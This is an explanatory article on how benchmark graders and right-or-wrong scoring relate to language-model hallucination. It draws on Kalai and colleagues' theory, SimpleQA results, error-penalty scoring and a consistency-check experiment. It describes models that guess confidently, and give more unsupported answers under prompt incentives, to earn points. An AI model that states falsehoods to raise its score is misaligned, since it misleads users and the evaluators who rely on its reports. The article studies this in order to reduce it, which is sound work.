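# The gap between grader-approved and factually correct outputs in language models

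## What graders measure and what makes an answer true

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. These models sometimes produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" Each gave a different, wrong expansion of the acronym, and none answered "I don't know" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

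Developers can't check every output of a model by hand, so most of what they know about its truthfulness comes from graders. A grader is anything that turns a model's output into a score. Developers use these scores to compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to train new models. A high score shows that the grader approved of the outputs, but how many of them are true depends on the grader and on the rule that converts its verdicts into points.

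### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer key. For each question, a benchmark's developers write down the answer they believe is correct, called the reference answer, and a script checks whether the model's answer matches it. This method is cheap to run and repeatable. However, Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that it fails valid answers written in an unexpected form. If the key contains "3/2", the script marks "1.5" wrong unless somebody has written a rule for that case.

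A program can instead test what an output does. Software benchmarks run unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to repair real faults in popular Python projects, and a repair passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Programs can also check a model's claims about its own work. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may end a session with "Your flight has been booked", and a grader can then query the database to see whether a reservation exists. However, a test checks only the cases its author thought of.

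Human raters score outputs or pick the better of two. Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the gold standard and uses it to calibrate other graders, but expert grading is slow and expensive.

SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, uses a judge model, which is a language model that grades responses. A ChatGPT model receives the reference answer and the response, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, read 300 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with two, though they did not formally study its accuracy. Judge models handle free-form text far better than string matching does, but they can give the same response different grades on different runs. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned-up version of the benchmark,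 used this variation to find responses that were hard to grade. They had the judge grade each response ten times at a setting that increases randomness, then read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. These included approximately right numbers, correct answers with extra detail, and partial refusals.

### Where graders enter training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. No grader checks for truth at this stage. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every sentence in the text is true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. In their idealised setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained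 model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

Post-training is everything the developer does after pretraining to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. It usually includes teaching the model to imitate good example answers and using human preferences in some way. Since people are too slow to score millions of outputs, developers often train a reward model on a sample of human preferences and use its score as the training reward.

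Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is the algorithm's only information about an answer's quality, so if a grader passes a false answer, the update makes similar answers more likely, just as it would for a true one. Graders also influence models outside reinforcement learning, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark score.

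### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a grader approves or rejects each of a model's responses. Each response is a true answer, a false answer, or an abstention, such as "I don't know". The numbers below are invented for a batch of 100 responses.

| Response | Grader's verdict | Name of the outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Approved | Correct approval | 55 |
| True answer | Rejected | False rejection | 3 |
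| False answer | Approved | False approval | 12 |
| False answer | Rejected | Correct rejection | 20 |
| No answer | No credit | Abstention | 10 |

The grader approved 55 + 12 = 67 responses, so a benchmark would publish the 67% approval rate as the model's accuracy. The real accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly with abstentions counted as not correct, is 55 + 3 = 58%. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is 90%. Of the 90 answers, 32 are false, an error rate of about 36%. The grader's verdicts would give only 23 wrong answers, an error rate of 26%.

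Twelve of the 67 approved answers are false, about 18%. The false-approval rate m is instead the share of all false answers that the grader accepts, which is 12 of 32, or 37.5%. The 18% depends on the model as well as the grader. With the same m, a model that produced fewer false answers would have fewer of them among its approved answers.

False approvals and false rejections also offset each other in the approval rate. Here, three false rejections cancel three of the twelve false approvals, so the approval rate exceeds accuracy by nine points. With twelve false rejections, the approval rate would have equalled accuracy despite 24 wrong verdicts, so a grader that gets the average right may still be unreliable on individual answers.

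Graders differ on what counts as abstention. Wei and colleagues grade a response as "not attempted" if it leaves out part of the reference answer without contradicting it. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades for SimpleQA, but its judge prompt lists incomplete answers as incorrect and reserves "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a factual claim. An incomplete answer can therefore raise the measured error rate under the *Cortex* prompt and lower coverage under Wei and colleagues' definition.

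### Two sources of the gap

A grader can be wrong about whether an answer is true, and the remedy is a better grader. The twelve false approvals in the table are errors of this kind, whether they came from a wrong reference answer, a missing test, or a rater or judge model misled by fluent prose. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that judge models sometimes pass long, incorrect solutions even in mathematics.

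A scoring rule can also reward guessing, and a more accurate grader doesn't fix that. If the grader in the example never erred, the 100 responses would score 58. If the model then guessed on the ten questions it declined and got two right, accuracy would rise to 60%, but the number of false answers would also rise, from 32 to 40. The score goes up even though every verdict is correct, because the rule gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions.

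Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined 2.6%. The second, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, but about 79% of the answers it gave were false, compared with about 57% for GPT-5-mini. A scoring rule that penalized errors even modestly would reverse the ranking, though the same answers would still count as correct.

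Under such a rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's probability of being right is above the confidence threshold, t = L/(1+L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A question has an open rubric if its text includes the scoring for errors and abstentions.

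To apply a threshold well, a model needs good calibration, meaning that its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be true. But calibration does not make answers true. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have no calibration error if it attached 0% confidence to each answer.

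The two faults can affect the same score. If a grader accepts some false answers and the scoring rule doesn't penalize errors, a guess can earn the point by being right or by being wrong but accepted. Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other, so fixing both requires correcting the answer key and also penalizing errors to reduce the incentive to guess.

### What "factually correct" means

All of this assumes that each answer is clearly true or false, which benchmark authors try to ensure. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked for questions with a single indisputable answer, had a second person answer each one independently, and kept only those where the two people's answers matched. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000. After setting aside disagreements caused by that person's errors or the judge's, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. For one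 question, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in both 2014 and 2015.

When Haas and colleagues rebuilt the set, they dropped 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions that had survived their earlier filters, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That share is not directly comparable with the 3%, because their filters had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which would tend to collect questions with faulty reference answers. They also gave numerical reference answers an acceptable range, so that the longitude of Lilongwe, for instance, may be anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. On the same 1,073 questions, this step alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The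 score is an average of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct.) The score rose because the old key had accepted too narrow a range of numbers, not because the model had improved.

Facts also change. SimpleQA avoids questions such as who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, and specifies a season instead. That keeps the benchmark stable, but people who use a model mostly want current facts, and an answer that matches a key written last year may now be false. For agents that search the web and write reports, Anthropic adds that the meaning of "correct" depends on the purpose, since a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards.

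Long answers can mix true and false claims, so an evaluation has to define what counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues count an output as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. Many evaluations instead split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and check them separately. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines factual precision as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one has a precision of 95% but is an error under Kalai and colleagues' definition. If each of 20 claims had an independent 95% chance of being true, only about 36% of such answers would contain no falsehoods.

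*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well cited sources support answers to medical questions, both by statement and by whole response. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

Claim-level precision doesn't account for omissions, so *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures factual recall, which is how much of the expected content an answer includes. Counting claims also requires a rule for those that are partly right. Under the instructions in *CLATTER* (2025), one unsupported component makes the whole claim unsupported, so an otherwise correct description of a parked motorcycle fails if the colour is wrong. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives a partially supported claim half a point.

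These claim-by-claim checks test whether some body of text supports a claim, which doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Older researchers mostly accepted such support as enough. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, which was the standard definition at the time. This definition suits summarising and translation, but it counts a summary that repeats an article's mistake as faithful and one that adds a true fact from elsewhere as hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues use the word to mean falsehood about the world, which is the sense that matters when someone asks a question without supplying a text.

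Citations involve both of the two senses, because a source can be real and still not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether the links in model-written research reports opened, whether the pages were on topic, and whether they supported the specific claims. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims were supported. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit of AI search and research tools, found citation accuracy of between 40% and 80%.

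These figures measure whether the cited pages support the claims, not how often the claims are false. A claim fails the last check by Onweller and colleagues if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. A true statement with the wrong reference therefore fails, and a false statement copied accurately from a mistaken web page passes.

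## How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, a benchmark that reports accuracy favours models that guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove a formal version of this (their Observation 1) and argue that it helps explain why hallucinations persist even though researchers know many ways to reduce them.

### Why abstaining never gets the best score

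Observation 1 concerns a single question with a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader scores every abstention 0 and every other response 0 or 1, with at least one receiving 1. The model is given these rules but not the answer key, so its uncertainty is represented by a probability for each possible key. Whatever those probabilities are, no abstention has the highest expected score.

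Every possible answer key accepts at least one substantive answer, so the substantive answers' probabilities of being acceptable add up to at least 1. Because there are finitely many of these answers, at least one must have a probability above zero. That probability is the answer's expected score, so giving that answer beats abstaining, which has an expected score of zero.

The size of the incentive to guess depends on the type of question. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no idea when someone was born and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Blind guessing would earn about three points over 1,000 such questions, but about 250 over 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. Similarly, Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) says that guessing beats declining on multiple-choice tests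 even for a model that knows nothing, whereas on open questions the model needs at least a faint idea of the answer.

The result assumes that some answer can earn the point. If a question has no acceptable answer and the grader rejects every response, guessing and abstaining both score zero. If the answer key lists "cannot be determined" as the right answer, a model that gives this response is answering correctly, not abstaining.

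Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, that Observation 1 holds for any language model, including one that looks things up. Search leaves the model unsure about fewer questions, but when it doesn't settle a question, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

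Observation 1 is a result about scores, though, and doesn't show that any actual model guesses for this reason.

### What the extra points cost

The preprint compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that signals when it is unsure and one that always guesses. Suppose, for example, that each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40, while Model B guesses on all of them and gets 4 right.

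Model B scores 64 and model A scores 60, so a leaderboard ranks B first, even though B gave 36 false answers and A gave none. A developer who trained B to decline when unsure would remove all 36 errors but lower its score by four points.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, compared earlier, are a real example of such a pair. The table gives their results on SimpleQA from three runs. OpenAI published the first, listing the newer model as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues conducted the other two. In the last run, they told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and to make their best guess if unsure. The final column is calculated from the others.

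| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| Published in 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Rerun | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| Rerun | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

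In the published figures, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, and it makes nearly three times as many errors. The exact shares differ in the rerun, but the pattern is the same.

When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, enough to overtake o4-mini. Its earlier deficit therefore came from declining more often, not from having less knowledge. Its error rate also rose by 55.9 points, or nearly ten new false answers for each additional correct one.

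Accuracy alone can't separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. In the original SimpleQA results from 2024, which Ravikumar reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. Claude would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy by guessing correctly on about 27% of the questions it declined. That rate seems high for uncertain answers, so GPT-4o probably had more knowledge, but guessing may still account for part of its nine-point lead.

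### How many benchmarks score this way

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each cover a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
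|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | An answer equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| SWE-bench | A code change that passes the unit tests | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as a minimum length | None |
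| WildBench | A judge model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that doesn't grade answers as right or wrong, but even its scale may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, and a judge might rate "I don't know" that way. A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

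The published version of the paper covers the same ten benchmarks as the preprint and reaches the same conclusion. The two versions differ only on how IFEval is graded. The preprint's table lists checks by a program, but in the 2026 text Kalai and colleagues describe grading by several language models. They add that an abstention might satisfy an IFEval instruction by accident, though this is unlikely and unintended.

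The survey is small, and the researchers chose its benchmarks for their influence. They looked at the leaderboards in June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know". One, a test for social bias, includes a question about who planted a bomb after two people of different religions fled the scene. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Ravikumar finds no credit for abstaining in four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), although a few newer leaderboards penalise errors.

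Still, developers used these tests to present their models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI published results on many of the same tests. Hallucination benchmarks also exist, but Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that they had "struggled to gain traction".

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination benchmarks would help much, because a model that declines to answer more often loses points on almost all other benchmarks. They contrast this with a model that begins too many replies with "Certainly". A single test for that habit is enough, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks.

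### Why models have gaps to guess about

The incentive to guess matters because models have many gaps in their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues explain these gaps by linking the task of generating true statements to that of telling true statements from false ones.

They start with a test for classifiers. Half of its examples are true statements from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are plausible false statements chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above a cutoff of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, the statement counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as invalid. The theorem is then:

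err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a calibration error, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total the training distribution gives them.

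The classifier can fail in two ways, and each implies errors in generation:

- **It accepts a false statement.** The model must have given this statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the statement at least that often. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it contributes at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- **It rejects a true statement.** The training distribution gives some total probability to statements below the cutoff, all of it to true ones. If δ is small, the model gives statements below the cutoff about the same total. But each true statement there can receive at most 1/|E|, so all of them together can receive at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability goes to false statements.

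In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work, the paper's co-author Vempala (2025) put the result this way: "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate".

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave statements above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up could improve its predictions, and training is designed to make this kind of improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit the argument, since the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

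#### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier has to fail on them. For facts like this, the theory gives a more specific bound based on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

Suppose the data contains 100 mentions of birthdays. Twenty people appear once each, and another ten appear eight times each. The singleton rate is 20%, because 20 of the 100 mentions are of people who appear only once, even though those people make up two thirds of everyone mentioned. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new, which is also about 20%. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so if it imitates the training text by stating a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of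 365.

So the errors in this argument come mainly from facts that the model never saw. The facts it saw once serve to estimate how many of those there are. Kalai and colleagues build their proof on the known guarantees for Turing's estimate. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The earlier rule of thumb, at least about 20% errors for a 20% singleton rate, leaves out the last three terms. The min|E_c| term subtracts only half a percentage point for birthdays. The N term subtracts about 12 points for a million examples but only 1.5 for 100 million, so the rule of thumb is accurate only for very large datasets. The rule is also close to the best possible bound, because the researchers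 show that a calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate near the singleton rate.

The bound also relies on the assumptions that every statement in the training data is true, that facts are random and unrelated to each other, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people as often as the training data mentions them. None of these holds exactly in practice. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text contains falsehoods, if facts can take several forms, or if users ask about different things. They also report that an experimental follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

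Rare facts don't explain every error. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount letters. In Kalai and colleagues' preprint, DeepSeek's V3 model answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes this harder. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D. Better models can avoid errors like this one, but they can't work out an unpublished birthday by reasoning.

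#### Why this doesn't make hallucination inevitable

All of these bounds subtract the calibration error δ, so they are weak when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is large and an error rate of zero is consistent with the theorem.

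In the theorem, avoiding errors requires poor calibration, where calibration means that the model's text matches the training text in a certain respect. To know when to decline, a model needs a different kind of calibration, in which its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that declines whenever its confidence is low can have this second kind and still be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

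According to Vempala, post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. This doesn't necessarily require a larger model. OpenAI's example is a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate its confidence.

### Do leaderboards cause the errors?

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training falls short of this because accuracy scoring rewards guessing, developers select models and methods partly by accuracy, and this selection makes released models guess more. Observation 1 proves the first claim. The second is plausible given how prominently developers report these benchmarks. There is much less evidence for the third.

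OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says they set the wrong incentives. Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". Pretraining produces errors before anyone runs a benchmark, so leaderboards can at most explain why later training doesn't remove them.

Some individual failures fit the theory but also fit other explanations. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Selection for accuracy may have taught it to guess, but it may equally never have learned to decline, or to recognise that it didn't know.

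The 2026 paper adds evidence that scoring models by accuracy makes reducing hallucinations look like a decline in performance. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. Accuracy fell for all four. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it fell from 71% to 61%, while the share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who judged this method by accuracy would reject it, though the experiment doesn't show that any developer has rejected a method for this reason.

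#### Experiments that change the incentive

Other studies have shown that changing the reward during training changes how often models decline to answer. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer at first. After training with a reward that also credited expressions of uncertainty, it declined 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

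Incentives in the prompt can also encourage guessing. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models by asking them to record details about people, such as their occupation, from texts that didn't contain them. The valid response was "cannot determine". When the prompt offered money for giving an answer, the share of unsupported occupation labels rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. A threat to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7%, even though the threat seemed to demand more care. Under such threats, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna abstained 49.8% of the time, down from 67.7%.

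These results make it more believable that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, but none of the experiments varies a leaderboard. A training reward changes a model's weights directly, and a prompt changes its response to one request, but a leaderboard affects a model only through developers' decisions. Ravikumar similarly distinguishes between the training signal, the selection of models for release, and decisions about deployment. In his view, changing benchmark scores would mainly affect selection, and would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark.

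#### The objection from post-training

Ravikumar also raises a serious objection to his own case for reform, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already used post-training to make some of their models better at abstaining, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. In the 2024 results, the share of questions that models declined ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o mini to 75.3% for Claude 3 Haiku. Developers evidently made very different choices under much the same leaderboards, so the pressure to score well on accuracy can't be overwhelming.

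He replies that post-training closes only part of the gap. He cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues across 20 datasets, in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, including in subjects the models had trained on. That average comes from only two pairs of models. The result also concerns training for reasoning, so it doesn't show that leaderboards were responsible.

Ravikumar further conjectures that post-training helps when a model registers its uncertainty but not when it is confident in a wrong answer. This may well be true, but it weakens the case for changing the scoring rule. A wrongly confident model will answer under almost any rule, because it estimates that the answer is worth the risk. Better incentives alone can therefore remove only errors about which the model is at least somewhat uncertain. GPT-5-mini still got about a fifth of SimpleQA questions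 wrong in the run where it declined most of them, and it was probably confident in some of those wrong answers.

He says that if post-training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of abstention, he would consider benchmark reform a useful addition but no longer a necessary one.

A more direct test of the causal claim would have two groups of developers choose from the same set of many candidate versions of one model, all from the same training process. One group would choose by accuracy and the other by a score that penalises errors. If the versions chosen for accuracy gave many more false answers, the difference would measure how much the selection rule contributes, separately from the training reward.

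## Scoring that penalises errors and credits declining to answer

Accuracy rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". An evaluator can change this by taking points off for wrong answers or by giving partial credit for declining. The two methods create the same incentive, and both are much older than language models.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of L for a wrong one, the expected score for giving it is:

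p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p(1 + L) − L, which is greater than 0 only when p is greater than the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L).

Alternatively, the evaluator can give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is p, so answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores to penalty scores. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), or −L. The conversion is the same for every response, so the two methods always rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues use credit for abstaining in their experiments because the incentive is easier to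 see. If abstaining gets 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

The table shows the four penalties they use. The last two columns give new scores for the imaginary models A and B on 100 questions. A answered 60 correctly and declined the other 40, while B answered 64 correctly and 36 incorrectly.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for an answer 80% likely to be right | Model A | Model B |
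|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | 60 | −260 |

(The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3, which is the figure in the published version.)

With a penalty of 1, B drops from first place to 32 points behind A. B got 4 of its 40 guesses right, or 10%, so A leads at any threshold above 10%, which is equivalent to any penalty above one ninth of a point.

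For the real pair, the same calculation using the SimpleQA rerun gives o4-mini about −56 points per 100 questions at L = 1 and GPT-5-mini about −5. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either model.

### Rejection in pattern recognition and negative marking in exams

C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and some smaller amount d for a rejection, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to classify an input only when the probability of being right is above 1 − d. A rejection penalty of 0.25 therefore gives a threshold of 75%. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, so the designer has to decide how to balance the two.

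Exam boards have used both versions of the rule. Until 2016, the SAT, an American university admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. The threshold was 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly, so blind guessing neither gained nor lost points on average. The American Mathematics Competitions for high-school students instead give credit for abstaining. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, which sets the threshold at 25%.

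These thresholds are far lower than the 75% or 90% that Kalai and colleagues use, because the exam penalties are mainly meant to cancel out the benefit of blind guessing. On the old SAT, a student who could rule out even one option gained on average by guessing. Some penalties are too small to offset even blind guessing. India's engineering entrance exam, JEE Main, gives 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options gains a quarter of a point on average.

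*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) applies a similar scheme to language models. A correct answer earns 4 points, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.5, 1 or 2 points, giving confidence thresholds for answering of 11%, 20% and 33%. The researchers removed the correct option from each question, so abstaining is the best response whatever the penalty. One version of the prompt states the scoring rule and allows abstention but doesn't reveal that every option is wrong.

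### Open rubrics

Evaluators of language models have traditionally applied penalties only when scoring the answers, without telling the model whether an error loses no points or nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question, which makes it an open rubric. For a threshold of 75%, they add a line instructing the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and explaining that an abstention counts as 75% correct. When there is no penalty, they instruct the model to make its best guess.

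They argue that without this line the right behaviour is ambiguous, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the context. Overstating an elevator's capacity on a sign is usually worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's specification for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A model could judge its chances perfectly and still lose points because it assumed a different penalty from the evaluator's.

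An evaluator can add the line to almost any existing benchmark, so it suits OpenAI's aim of changing the main accuracy tests themselves.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers more reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. If not, it declines to answer.

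Each model's comparison score, without the check, is the average over the same two answers, which reduces the effect of chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded everything using the standard SimpleQA prompt.

Each model answered the question with no stated rule (the closed rubric) and with each of the four rules. Each table cell gives the average penalty score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
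|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which fell by 3 to 13 points with the check. The share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second. That share fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

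With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. But the second column shows that penalising errors was enough to favour the check at L = 1, even when the models didn't know about the penalty. Stating the rule also removed the conflict with accuracy at L = 0, because a model that knows there is no penalty can guess, and it made the models adjust their behaviour even without the check. At L = 1, for example, Grok 4 without the check scored 0.22 when the rule was stated and 0.02 when it wasn't.

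At L = 0, errors carry no penalty and declining has no benefit, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points under the open rubric therefore comes from choosing better answers, which is a different method from the one that lowered accuracy under the closed rubric. Kalai and colleagues would presumably reply that the advantage of telling a system the rule is that it can switch methods.

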